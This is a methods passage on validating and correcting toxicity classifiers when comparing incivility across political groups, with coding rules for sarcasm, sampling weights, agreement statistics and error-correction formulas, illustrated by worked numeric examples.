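GPT-4.1 missed more severe tweets from the radical right than it wrongly labelled severe, so Törnberg and Chueri conclude that their estimates for the radical right are lower bounds. This holds for the radical right's own level of incivility, but its difference from other parties also depends on the errors for those parties. In this sample, unequal undercounts make the radical right's lead over conservatives look too small and its lead over liberals too large, while its lead over social democrats is about right. With so few tweets, these differences in undercount could easily be chance. The sample also consists mostly of borderline tweets, so errors on ordinary tweets are probably smaller.

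Törnberg and Chueri found the same effects of populism, government and time with a third classifier, which they released so that others can rerun the study. They trained it mainly on GPT-4.1's labels, so it would probably reproduce any error GPT-4.1 makes about a particular party. Perspective is a weaker tool but a more independent check.

### What the evidence says about the parties

The best-supported finding is that politicians are ruder on Twitter in opposition than in government. Three separately built classifiers show this pattern, across Congress and 26 parliaments. A party can also change roles while keeping many of its habits of speech, so those habits are less likely to explain the gap. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because classifiers miss hostile sarcasm and opposition politicians may use more of it than ministers do. The link between populism and incivility is nearly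 as well supported, but populist politicians may also attack more openly than others. Classifiers would then detect a larger share of their attacks and exaggerate the difference.

These studies do not establish whether Democrats or Republicans are ruder. Perspective scores rose fastest among liberal Democrats up to 2019 and were slightly higher for Republican posts in 2024, but the first study covers politicians and the second covers the public, with a different party in the White House. Ordinary differences in topic, vocabulary or sarcasm could account for the 2024 gap and part of the 2019 one. There may still be a real difference, which could be larger than the one Perspective measured or run the other way. To find out, researchers would need to estimate Perspective's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each party, using tweets that people had judged after reading the surrounding conversation.

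## Checking a sample of posts by hand

To find out how often a classifier misjudges each group's posts, people have to read some of them and decide which are offensive. The most common mistake is to read only the posts the classifier flagged, which reveals false positives but not the attacks it missed.

In the earlier example, 25 percent of group B's posts are offensive, against 20 percent of group A's. But the classifier misses much of B's sarcasm and flags only 13,750 of B's 100,000 posts, against 20,000 of A's 100,000. Coders who read all the flagged posts and discard the false positives are left with 10,000 offensive posts from B and 16,000 from A, or 10 percent against 16. A still wrongly looks more offensive than B, now by 60 percent, up from 45 percent before the check. The coders haven't read B's 86,250 unflagged posts, which include 15,000 offensive ones.

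Checking only flagged posts measures precision, which does not depend on how many attacks the classifier missed. About 80 percent of A's flagged posts and 73 percent of B's turn out to be offensive, and a researcher could publish those figures as evidence that the classifier works for both groups. Finding the missed attacks requires a sample that includes low-scoring posts from both groups.

### Writing the rules

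Coders need a definition of offence before they see any posts, with rules for posts whose wording doesn't match what the writer meant. The rules below would fit a definition such as "insults, demeans or threatens a person or a group". The example posts are invented.

| Case | Post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Praise as an attack | "Lovely speech, Dan. We all learned so much." | Offensive if the thread shows that the speech went badly and the writer is mocking Dan |
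| Neutral words as an attack | "Did you write this all by yourself?" | Offensive to a colleague, harmless to a proud child |
| Mock insult | "You absolute muppet, I've saved you a seat." | Harmless if the thread shows that the two are on friendly terms |
| Friends joking about someone else | "Let's invite Tom, we need someone to laugh at." | Offensive, because Tom is not in on the joke |
| Quoted insult, writer objects | "He called her a 'stupid cow' and nobody said a word." | Harmless |
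| Quoted insult, writer agrees | "'Stupid cow' is about right." | Offensive |
| Swearing at a thing | "This fucking printer." | Harmless |

Coders also need a "cannot tell" label, like the one in the prompt for language models. If they have to guess, they will probably judge the post by its wording, which is the same mistake the classifier makes.

When a post might be sarcastic, the coder should write down what it means in plain words before labelling it. The idea comes from *iSarcasm*, a collection of tweets for which Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy asked the people who posted sarcastic tweets to explain each one and rewrite it without the sarcasm. One person had thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and their rewritten version complained that the writer had embarrassed them in front of a large audience. Paraphrases also help to settle disputes between coders. If two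 coders' paraphrases differ, they disagree about what the post means, and reading more of the thread may help. If their paraphrases match but their labels differ, the label's definition is unclear and the researcher has to fix it.

The coders should try the rules on practice posts from outside the sample, and the researcher should finalise the rules before the real labelling starts. Wu and Resnick gave their crowdworkers five practice comments with experts' answers, then let them start only if they got four clear-cut questions right. Clear-cut questions screen out careless workers but don't test whether coders can recognise a sneer, so the practice set should include hostile sarcasm and mock insults.

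### Drawing the sample

The simplest design is a random sample from each group, which needs no weights. Wu and Resnick recommend it when offensive and harmless posts are about equally common. If only 3 percent of posts are offensive, a random sample of 500 will contain about 15 offensive ones, too few to say much about them. In that case, Wu and Resnick advise using the classifier's scores to choose the sample, taking more posts than a random sample would from score ranges that contain few. In their simulations, they took up to 200 posts from each of ten ranges.

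This design requires weights because a sampled post from a crowded range represents more posts than one from a sparse range. Suppose the researcher samples 200 of group B's posts from each of three ranges, and the coders judge them all correctly.

| Classifier's score | B's posts | Sampled | Offensive in sample | Weight per sampled post | Estimated offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60,000 | 200 | 30 | 300 | 9,000 |
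| Middle, not flagged | 26,250 | 200 | 46 | 131.25 | 6,038 |
| High, flagged | 13,750 | 200 | 145 | 68.75 | 9,969 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 221 | | 25,007 |

Each post's weight is the number of posts in its range divided by the number sampled from that range. With weights, the estimated rate for B is 25 percent, which is correct. Without them it would be 221 out of 600, or 37 percent. Leaving out the weights also makes sensitivity look too high. The classifier flagged 145 of the 221 offensive posts in the sample, or 66 percent, but the weighted figure is 9,969 out of 25,007, or 40 percent. A researcher who forgot the weights would wrongly conclude that the classifier caught most of B's offensive posts.

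Each group needs its own weights, because each range will contain a different number of posts from A than from B. The low range should also get more than an equal share of the coders' time, because one wrong label there moves B's estimated rate by 0.3 points, compared with 0.07 in the flagged range, and because polite attacks end up there.

Searching for posts tagged #sarcasm is a poor substitute. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm* carries such a tag. Oprea and Magdy also looked at an older collection in which people had labelled tweets with the sarcasm tags removed. The labellers judged 58 percent of the originally tagged tweets not to be sarcastic. A tagged sample would therefore contain an unusual kind of sarcasm, often one that is hard to recognise without the tag.

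### What the coders should see

Coders should not see the classifier's scores. Someone who knows that a post scored 0.95 may look for a reason to call it offensive, and the labels would then partly reflect the classifier they are meant to test. The researcher should also shuffle both groups and all score ranges into one list, so that if a coder gets tired or stricter over time, the change affects both groups similarly.

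Coders should see the thread. Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020), in *Reactive Supervision*, collected 10,300 tweets whose writers later said they had been sarcastic, and 78 percent of those tweets were replies. A coder who saw only the tweets would miss the remark that prompted most of them. Later posts can be just as useful, since a laughing reply is often the best evidence that an insult was friendly. The researcher has to give coders the same kind of context for both groups.

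Whether to hide the group from coders is a harder decision. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hiding it with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. Participants read statements such as "Democrats say the tax system should be implemented differently" and said whether the party was for the policy, against it or taking no position. For some participants, an "X" replaced the party's name. Hiding the name did not reduce the differences between coders of different ideologies, which were already small. In a later, exploratory analysis, hiding the name did help with vague statements like the one about tax. Vagueness lowered the share of correct answers by about 45 percentage points when people saw the party and by 30 when they didn't.

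These judgements were about policy rather than offence, but a sarcastic post can also be read in more than one way, and coders may interpret it using what they already think of the group. But hiding the group can remove information that a coder needs. In the 2019 study of dialect by Sap and colleagues, workers called fewer African-American English tweets offensive when they knew the probable dialect.

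One way to deal with this is to label in two rounds. In the first round, coders see the thread without names, profile pictures or party labels. In the second, they learn the poster's group for the posts they marked "cannot tell" and label those posts again, and the researcher keeps both labels. If coders then mostly label group A's doubtful posts harmless and group B's offensive, the researcher can report how much of the difference between the groups depends on knowing the group. The thread itself will often reveal the group, so the first round can't fully hide it.

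### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

At least two coders should label every post in the sample independently, and more coders are better if the judgement is subjective. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, two ratings were enough to come close to the average of ten ratings for 37 percent of comments, and five were enough for 78 percent.

The share of posts on which coders agree is a misleading measure, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

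alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders label 20 posts. They agree that 4 are offensive and 12 are harmless, and they disagree about the other 4. The observed disagreement is 4 out of 20, or 0.20. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 40 differ. Of those labels, 12 are "offensive" (two for each of the 4 agreed posts and one for each of the 4 disputed ones) and 28 are "harmless", so the chance is 2 × 12/40 × 28/39, or 0.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.43, or about 0.54.

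Now suppose the coders label 20 posts from a politer group. They agree that 1 is offensive and 15 are harmless, and again disagree about 4.

| | Agreed offensive | Agreed harmless | Disputed | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 80% | 0.54 |
| Politer group | 1 | 15 | 4 | 80% | 0.24 |

Alpha is much lower for the politer group, even though the coders disagreed equally often, because chance alone would produce more agreement when nearly all labels are the same. A low alpha in one group is a reason to look at the disputed posts, but it does not prove that the coders understood that group less well. It is best to publish alpha, raw agreement and the counts for each group.

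Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators reached 0.755 on hate speech, which allows tentative conclusions, and 0.659 on sarcasm, which is just too low for even those.

Those limits are demanding, and a simulation by the research project destiny-evidence shows why. Two coders who each labelled 80 percent of records correctly agreed on only 67 percent of records, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, was 0.32. A third coder can decide the disputed posts. If all three are right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final label will be right about 90 percent of the time.

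The main weakness of using a third coder is that the coders' mistakes may not be independent. If the thread is missing, or none of the three knows an in-joke, they will all make the same mistake, and it will never appear as a dispute. The third coder can settle only the disagreements that the first two had. Discussion is an alternative to a third coder and can bring out facts that one person missed, though the more senior or stubborn coder may win. Either way, the researcher should calculate alpha from the labels the coders gave before any discussion, and whoever settles the dispute should not know the classifier's score.

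### How well people recognise sarcasm

Hand labels can be wrong too, because people often misread tone in writing. Across five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) found that people overestimate how well they convey tone in e-mails. They attribute this to the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective, since the writer "hears" the intended tone and the reader does not. *You're Joking*, an Association for Psychological Science article on three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, reports that readers were poor at judging the tone of e-mails from both friends and strangers. Some took friendly teasing as hostile and others took a cutting remark as praise, and toxicity classifiers make both errors too.

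*iSarcasm* shows how large the problem can be. Oprea and Magdy had three people label each of 459 test tweets, whose writers had already said which ones they meant sarcastically. They chose labellers of the same country and gender to limit cultural differences, and took the majority label as the readers' judgement.

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
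| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30 percent of the sarcastic tweets, and 45 percent of those they called sarcastic were sincere. Pairs of readers agreed only weakly, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.39. The readers still had an F1 of 0.62, far better than the 0.36 of the best program Oprea and Magdy tested, which predates today's language models.

These figures probably overstate the errors of trained coders who can see the thread. Oprea and Magdy do not mention showing readers the conversation, and many of the tweets were harmless jokes, such as one about dieting by staring into the fridge. The tweet writers' statements are also an imperfect standard for offence, because an insult that nobody notices has not yet offended anyone.

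Still, a 30 percent miss rate would matter in the A/B example. Suppose the sample is properly weighted and coders recognise every attack in A's posts and all 10,000 of B's that the classifier flagged. To put the groups in the right order, they also have to recognise more than two thirds of B's 15,000 attacks that the classifier missed. If they recognised 70 percent, the share in *iSarcasm*, their estimate for B would be 20.5 percent, barely above A's 20 percent. If they recognised only half, it would be 17.5 percent and the order would be wrong.

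The example is extreme because 60 percent of B's attacks are sarcastic remarks that the classifier missed. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 datasets, cites a study that found irony in 11 percent of hateful Italian tweets. If irony is that rare, missing 30 percent of the ironic attacks would lower a group's estimated rate by only about a thirtieth. But the 11 percent figure also comes from human labellers, so it leaves out any irony they missed.

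Poor hand labels also distort the evaluation of the classifier. Song, Tolochko and colleagues (2020) found in simulations for *In Validations We Trust?* that researchers are much more likely to draw the wrong conclusion about a program if they test it against poor hand labels. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes, and 250 of 1,000 posts are offensive. The coders recognise 70 percent of the offensive posts but also call 10 percent of the harmless ones offensive, so they label 250 posts offensive, of which 175 are. Measured against these labels, the perfect classifier has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the coders, such as missing the same sarcasm, will look perfect.

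### Testing the coders with known sarcasm

To measure how much sarcasm the coders miss in each group, the researcher can slip in posts whose meaning is already known. Shmueli and colleagues found such posts automatically by searching Twitter for replies containing "being sarcastic" and using the pronoun to identify who had been sarcastic. "I was only being sarcastic" points to an earlier tweet by the same person, "Why are you being sarcastic?" to one by the person addressed, and "She was just being sarcastic!" to one by somebody else in the thread. If more than one earlier tweet fitted, they discarded the thread.

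In 48 days, Shmueli and colleagues collected about 65,000 replies saying that someone was being sarcastic. They discarded 77 percent because the program could not tell whom the reply was about. That left 15,000 sarcastic tweets, of which 10,300 had been explained as sarcastic by their own author and 4,700 by another reader. The researchers checked 200 tweets of each of the three kinds by hand and found that the method had identified 97 to 98.5 percent correctly.

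These tweets cannot show how common sarcasm is, because they include only sarcasm that somebody thought to point out, and they may not be hostile. They can be used to test coders, though. The researcher collects some from each group, keeps the attacks, deletes the reply that reveals the sarcasm, and mixes them into the coders' list. If the coders recognise 80 percent of A's sarcastic attacks and 50 percent of B's, the hand labels also have unequal error rates, and the researcher needs coders who know B better.

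### Coders' beliefs

Coders who understand a post may still disagree about whether it is offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people without using swear words ("Where is white history month?"), five used swear words harmlessly, and five were in African-American English. The table gives the correlation between raters' beliefs and how offensive they found two of these kinds of post.

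| Rater's beliefs | Anti-Black posts | Harmless swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | +0.11 |

The same beliefs that made raters more tolerant of anti-Black posts made them less tolerant of swearing. The strongest link was between scores on a scale of racist beliefs and ratings of the anti-Black posts, a correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. The correlations for swearing were small, and the study used only 15 hand-picked posts. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, the links for anti-Black posts were weaker but in the same direction.

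If one group swears a lot and the other makes polite racist remarks, conservative coders would tend to rate the first group worse and the second group better than liberal coders would. The choice of coders can also affect how good the classifier looks. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low, a difference just short of statistical significance.

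Matching coders to posts by race alone would not have solved this. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African-American English, while conservative raters in the second study found such posts more offensive than liberal raters did. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers ask coders about their attitudes and publish the answers. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* found little information about the coders in the 63 datasets it reviewed, and no systematic record of whether any of the coders had been targets of abuse.

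### One correct label or several

Researchers take two views of disagreement between coders. The traditional view is that each post has one correct label, that disagreement is error, and that better training, more coders and a way of settling disputes will bring the labels closer to the truth. Song and colleagues take this view when they warn about poor hand labels. Supporters of the other view, which they call perspectivism, hold that some posts have more than one reasonable reading and that a majority vote discards information about who reads them how, so they publish every coder's label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys this work, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest in which programs learn from coders' disagreements, including those about sarcasm and irony.

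A much-used example is EPIC (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023), a collection of short English conversations from Twitter and Reddit. According to *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023), 74 people, balanced by gender and nationality, gave 14,172 labels to 3,000 pairs of posts and replies, usually five labels per pair. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that in 66 percent of the pairs, they disagreed about whether the reply was ironic.

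The 66 percent disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems that a reply can have several valid readings, because coder error alone could produce it. If every reply had one correct label and each coder got it right 80 percent of the time, five coders would all agree on only about 33 percent of replies and disagree on the other 67. Frenda and colleagues found better evidence. In their study, the perception of irony varied between generations and between nationalities, which random mistakes would not produce.

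van der Velden and colleagues allow for both positions. Disagreement can be a mistake, they argue, or it can be valid because the text is ambiguous. Agreement can also mislead if all the coders come from the same background. Clearer rules reduce the mistakes, and a more varied panel reduces the risk of misleading agreement, but neither will make an ambiguous post clear.

In a comparison of groups, keeping every label takes no extra work and lets the researcher check whether the result depends on who did the labelling. The researcher should still correct coders who misapply a written rule, but keep the labels of those who apply it properly and read a post differently.

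### Coders from inside or outside the group

Insiders know the dialect, the running jokes and the reclaimed words, so they are less likely to mistake a mock insult for abuse or a sneer for praise. *iSarcasm* cites a 2016 study by Joshi and colleagues in which trained linguists from India relabelled American tweets for sarcasm. The linguists disagreed with the American labellers more than the Americans disagreed among themselves. They also disagreed more with each other, which suggests they were less sure.

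Insiders may also excuse their own side. They can be from the writers' group or from the group being written about, and the two may judge the same post very differently. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes HS-Brexit, a collection of tweets about Brexit in which three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled every tweet for hate speech. A researcher can therefore compare how the people most likely to be targets and the others judged the same text.

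The same design works for comparing two groups, provided that every coder labels posts from both. Here is an invented result.

| Coders | A's posts judged offensive | B's posts judged offensive |
|---|---|---|
| From A's community | 15% | 26% |
| From B's community | 24% | 19% |
| Both, averaged | 19.5% | 22.5% |

On average, the coders rated B as slightly more offensive, but each community rated the other as worse, so the order depends on who judges. If both communities had rated B as more offensive, that would have been much stronger evidence than the average alone. Letting each community label only its own posts would have given rates of 15 and 19 percent, and nobody could have told whether the gap came from the posts or from the coders.

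## Correcting the comparison with the hand-checked sample

Hand labels for both groups can correct the comparison between them, but many researchers use the labels only to report how accurate the classifier is, then compare its raw counts. Three corrections are in common use, and groups A and B can illustrate all of them. Of A's posts, 20 percent are offensive and the classifier flags 20 percent. Of B's, 25 percent are offensive but the classifier flags only 13.75 percent.

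### Why reporting accuracy is not enough

For *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan used Perspective in November 2022 to score 448,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection. Perspective had an accuracy of 92 percent and an F1 of 0.79 against the majority view of the people who labelled the comments. It flagged comments that disclosed a race or ethnicity too often, although the correlation between its errors and such disclosures was only 0.12.

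That was enough to change the results of two regressions. In the first, the human labels showed a direct link between a comment's likes and whether it disclosed an identity, but the link disappeared with Perspective's labels. In the second, comments with more likes looked slightly less toxic with Perspective's labels, but not with the human labels. Perspective would probably be less than 92 percent accurate on a new study's posts, because Jigsaw released Civil Comments as training data and Perspective may have learned from these comments.

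TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85 percent reported a measure such as precision or recall, 19 percent mentioned that the classifier made errors, and one study corrected for them.

The classifier in the A/B example correctly labels 92 percent of A's posts and 81 percent of B's, or 87 percent overall, but it still puts the groups in the wrong order. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90 percent accurate. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

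### Inverting the error formula

The first correction works backwards from the measured rate. If all of a group's posts were harmless, the classifier would still flag a share equal to its false-positive rate. Every offensive post that replaces a harmless one raises the chance of a flag from the false-positive rate to the sensitivity. The true rate is therefore the excess of flags over the false-positive rate, divided by that rise:

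true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For A it gives (20 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 20 percent. For B it gives (13.75 − 5) ÷ (40 − 5), or 25 percent.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates separately for each group. If they pool the hand labels, they will find that the classifier caught 26,000 of 45,000 offensive posts, and they will use that sensitivity of 57.8 percent in the formula for both groups.

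| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 25% |
| Measured rate | 20% | 13.75% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 28.4% | 16.6% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 20% | 25% |

The pooled correction leaves the groups in the wrong order and increases the false difference between them from 6.25 points to almost 12, because the formula enlarges any difference.

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) found the same thing in real text. They counted how often party manifestos and news articles appealed to each of 19 values, such as security or achievement, and checked the counts against expert labels. For the value on which manifestos and news differed most, the true difference was 10.2 points, and the pooled correction made it 30.4. Across all the values, corrections of this type inflated the differences 2.6 to 3.9 times.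 The classifier found a larger share of the relevant sentences in manifestos than in news, and also raised more false alarms there.

Using separate error rates removed the inflation on average, but the estimates became too imprecise to detect any of the nine real differences between manifestos and news. The formula divides by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so it magnifies any sampling error when the classifier is weak.

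### Adding the average shortfall

The second correction does not use the classifier's error rates. In a random sample of each group's posts, the researcher subtracts the share that the classifier flagged from the share that the coders judged offensive. The difference is negative if the classifier flagged too many posts. The researcher then adds this difference to the classifier's rate for all of the group's posts to get the corrected rate.

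In a typical sample from A, the coders judge 20 percent offensive and the classifier also flags 20 percent, so the rate stays at 20 percent. In B, the coders judge 25 percent offensive but the classifier flags only 13.75 percent. Adding the shortfall of 11.25 points corrects the rate to 25 percent.

The classifier helps when the sample is unrepresentative, although the calculation above looks circular because the coders' own share was already 25 percent. Suppose that 25 percent of the posts sampled from A are offensive, five points too many. The classifier will typically flag 23.75 percent of the sample, more than it flags in the whole group, which indicates that the sample is more offensive than the group. The shortfall is 1.25 points and the corrected rate is 21.25 percent, so the correction removes three quarters of the error. If B's sample also contains five points too many offensive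 posts, or 30 percent, the classifier flags only 15.5 percent of it. The shortfall is 14.5 points and the corrected rate is 28.25 percent, so about two thirds of the error remains.

Statisticians call this idea prediction-powered inference. The design-based supervised learning of Egami and colleagues is a version for regressions. It gives every post a corrected label, which for an unread post is simply a prediction based on the machine's label. For a post that the coders read, it is

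prediction + (hand label − prediction) ÷ chance of being sampled

If the coders read 200 of 100,000 posts, each post had a 0.002 chance of selection, so each error they find counts 500 times. In B they will typically find 30 missed attacks and 7 or 8 false positives, an average net of 22.5 missed attacks. Multiplied by 500 and divided by 100,000 posts, that equals the shortfall of 11.25 points. If the sample takes more posts from some score ranges than from others, each error is divided by that post's own chance of selection. This works as long as every post had a known chance above zero, so it doesn't work for a sample drawn only from flagged posts.

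Using the coders' labels for the posts they read and the machine's labels for the rest can introduce bias, according to Baumann and colleagues, who include this shortcut in their comparison. Here it would move B's rate from 13.75 to about 13.77 percent.

Yeste and Rosso's results favour correcting each group with its own labels. Among 684 comparisons between documents from nine languages, the expert labels showed 126 clear differences. The classifier's counts detected 49 percent of them, the hand labels alone 74 percent, and the shortfall correction, applied to the classifier's probabilities, 86 percent. A different team annotated each language, so the correction may have partly fitted the teams' labelling habits, which would improve its match with the expert labels without making it more accurate about the texts.

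The shortfall correction also works on average scores. For VADER, coders would rate a sample on the same scale from -1 to +1, and the researcher would subtract VADER's ratings from theirs and add the average difference to the group's average VADER score. If misread sarcastic thanks raise a group's average by 0.044, the expected correction is -0.044.

### Modelling the errors in a regression

Groups often differ in ways that the researcher wants to hold constant, such as topic, platform or the age of the accounts. The third correction uses a regression that holds these constant and also accounts for the classifier's errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call their version maximum likelihood adjustment and provide it as a package for the statistics program R.

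The model has two parts. One gives the chance that a post is offensive, depending on its group and anything else of interest. The other, the error model, gives the chance that the classifier flags a post, depending on its group and whether it is offensive. For a post that coders have read, both parts apply directly. For an unread post, the program gets the chance of a flag by adding the chance that the post is offensive and correctly flagged to the chance that it is harmless and wrongly flagged. This is the measured-rate formula applied to each post. The program then searches for the parameter values that make all the labels, human and machine, most probable.

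In the A/B example, the odds that a post is offensive are 0.25 in A (20 to 80) and 0.33 in B (25 to 75), so the true odds ratio of B to A is 1.33, while the raw flags give an odds ratio of 0.64. With 200 hand labels per group, the model's estimate averages 1.33, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.9. Leaving group out of the error model would be the same mistake as pooling the error rates.

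TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested several corrections on simulated datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 observations, with 100 to 400 hand labels and classifiers that were right 72 to 74 percent of the time.

| What the classifier measures | Its errors | Uncorrected estimate | Corrections that found the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanatory variable | Random | Too close to zero | Regression calibration, multiple imputation, maximum likelihood |
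| An explanatory variable | Related to the outcome | Wrong sign | Multiple imputation, maximum likelihood |
| The outcome | Random | Biased | Maximum likelihood |
| The outcome | Related to an explanatory variable | Far off | Maximum likelihood |

A comparison of how offensive two groups are falls in the bottom row when the classifier's errors differ between the groups. In that row, the adjustment was much more precise than hand labels alone only when the dataset was large. It was still biased when the researchers deliberately left a relevant variable out of the error model, and with few hand labels its confidence intervals were unreliable for some estimates. On the real Civil Comments data, the researchers corrected both regressions with 10,000 random hand labels, far more than most studies collect.

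The top half of the table covers studies that use offence to explain something else, such as how many likes a post gets. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) describes a language model that labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. A regression on those labels understated the pay advantage of remote jobs by nearly 40 percent. A check of the flagged postings would have found few errors, but the model had missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid more. Farahat estimates that about two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. Similarly, if sarcastic attacks are more popular than open insults and the classifier counts them as harmless, offensive posts will look less popular than they are.

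### What the classifier adds to the hand labels

A researcher with a random sample of hand labels could ignore the classifier and report the share of texts the coders put in each category. That estimate is already unbiased, so the only reason to add the classifier is to make it more precise. A more precise estimate has a smaller standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

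For hand labels alone, the standard error of a share is the square root of share × (1 − share) ÷ number of labels. With 200 labels, it is 2.8 percentage points for A and 3.1 for B.

The standard error of the shortfall correction depends on how often the coders and the classifier disagree. Each post contributes +1 for a missed attack, -1 for a false positive and 0 for agreement. The variance of these numbers is the share of misjudged posts minus the square of the shortfall. In A, the classifier misjudges 8 percent of posts and the shortfall is zero, so the standard error is √(0.08 ÷ 200), or 2.0 points. In B, it misjudges 18.75 percent and the shortfall is 0.1125, which gives √(0.175 ÷ 200), or 3.0 points. Sampling error in the 100,000 machine labels adds almost nothing to either standard error.

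| With 200 random hand labels per group | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 2.8 points | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Inverted error formula | 2.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Shortfall correction | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Tuned shortfall correction | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

In A, adding the classifier helps as much as doubling the hand labels from 200 to 400. In B, it helps as much as about 14 extra labels, because it detects so little of B's sarcasm. The inverted formula's estimate for B is twice as imprecise as an estimate from the hand labels alone.

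The tuned version in the last row gives the classifier less influence where it is less reliable. With yes-or-no labels, it is a weighted average. In B's sample, 73 percent of flagged posts and 17.4 percent of unflagged posts are offensive. Weighting these rates by the shares of all B's posts that are flagged and unflagged gives 0.1375 × 73 + 0.8625 × 17.4, or 25 percent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples no estimator using only these labels is more precise, and that the maximum likelihood approach is equally precise. A regression with the group as its only variable is therefore no more precise than the weighted average, but regression becomes worthwhile when the researcher wants to hold other variables constant.

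They also prove that the inverted formula is always less precise than the shortfall correction unless the classifier is perfect. In their test on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with a tenth of the choices labelled by hand, the inverted formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the tuned correction.

Their ranking applies when the hand-labelled posts are a random sample of the posts under study. The inverted formula has an advantage when a researcher has to reuse old labels. Suppose B's true rate rises from 25 to 35 percent, but its members insult people in the same way as before. The classifier will then flag 17.25 percent. Adding the old shortfall of 11.25 points gives 28.5 percent, which is too low, while the formula gives (17.25 − 5) ÷ 35, or 35 percent. The shortfall changes with the amount of offence even if the error rates stay constant.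 But if B also becomes more sarcastic, both corrections will be wrong, so a long-running project needs some fresh labels in every period.

### How many labels a comparison needs

The standard error formula can be solved for the number of labels needed. For a 95 percent interval of ±2 points around one group's rate, the researcher multiplies the spread by (1.96 ÷ 0.02)², or about 9,600. With hand labels alone, this gives about 1,540 posts for A and 1,800 for B. The shortfall correction lowers the number to about 770 for A but only to about 1,680 for B.

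A comparison adds up the spreads of both groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the rule is:

labels per group = (2.8 ÷ difference)² × (spread in A + spread in B)

Detecting the true difference of 5 points between A and B therefore takes about 1,090 labels per group without the classifier, 800 with the shortfall correction and 700 with the tuned version. A difference half as large needs four times as many. With 200 labels per group, even the tuned correction's interval would typically run from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so we could not tell which group was more offensive.

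The researcher can estimate the spreads from a pilot of about 100 posts per group. If the budget is fixed, the harder group should get more of the labels, here about 60 percent for B, though the gain is only about 4 percent. The division across score ranges matters more. The earlier design for B, with 200 posts from each of three ranges, has a standard error of 1.8 points, the same as a simple random sample of 600. Taking 330 from the low range, 170 from the middle and 100 from the flagged range lowers it to 1.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the many low-scoring posts.

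These figures assume that posts are independent. Posts by the same person resemble each other, so 800 posts by 50 people give less information about a group than 800 posts by 800 people. To account for this, researchers usually resample whole authors a few thousand times and measure how much the result varies, as Yeste and Rosso did with documents. They found that with about 22 annotated documents per language (several hundred sentences), the shortfall correction did as well as the raw counts overall and better on clear differences. With about six documents per language, it did worse than the raw counts.

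### When to drop the classifier

In the A/B example, the plain shortfall correction saves about 290 labels per group, or 580 in all. Hand-labelling that many posts would take about five hours at the pace of González-Bustamante's coders, and setting up and documenting a classifier can easily take longer. Labelling more posts by hand is therefore often better for a single comparison of two groups. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend starting with hand labels and using a classifier only if those aren't enough to answer the question. The same labels can later correct the classifier.

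The plain shortfall correction can be less precise than hand labels alone. This would happen if the classifier caught fewer than a third of B's attacks, with the same false-positive rate, because its errors would add more noise than its labels removed. The tuned version avoids this by shrinking the classifier's influence towards zero.

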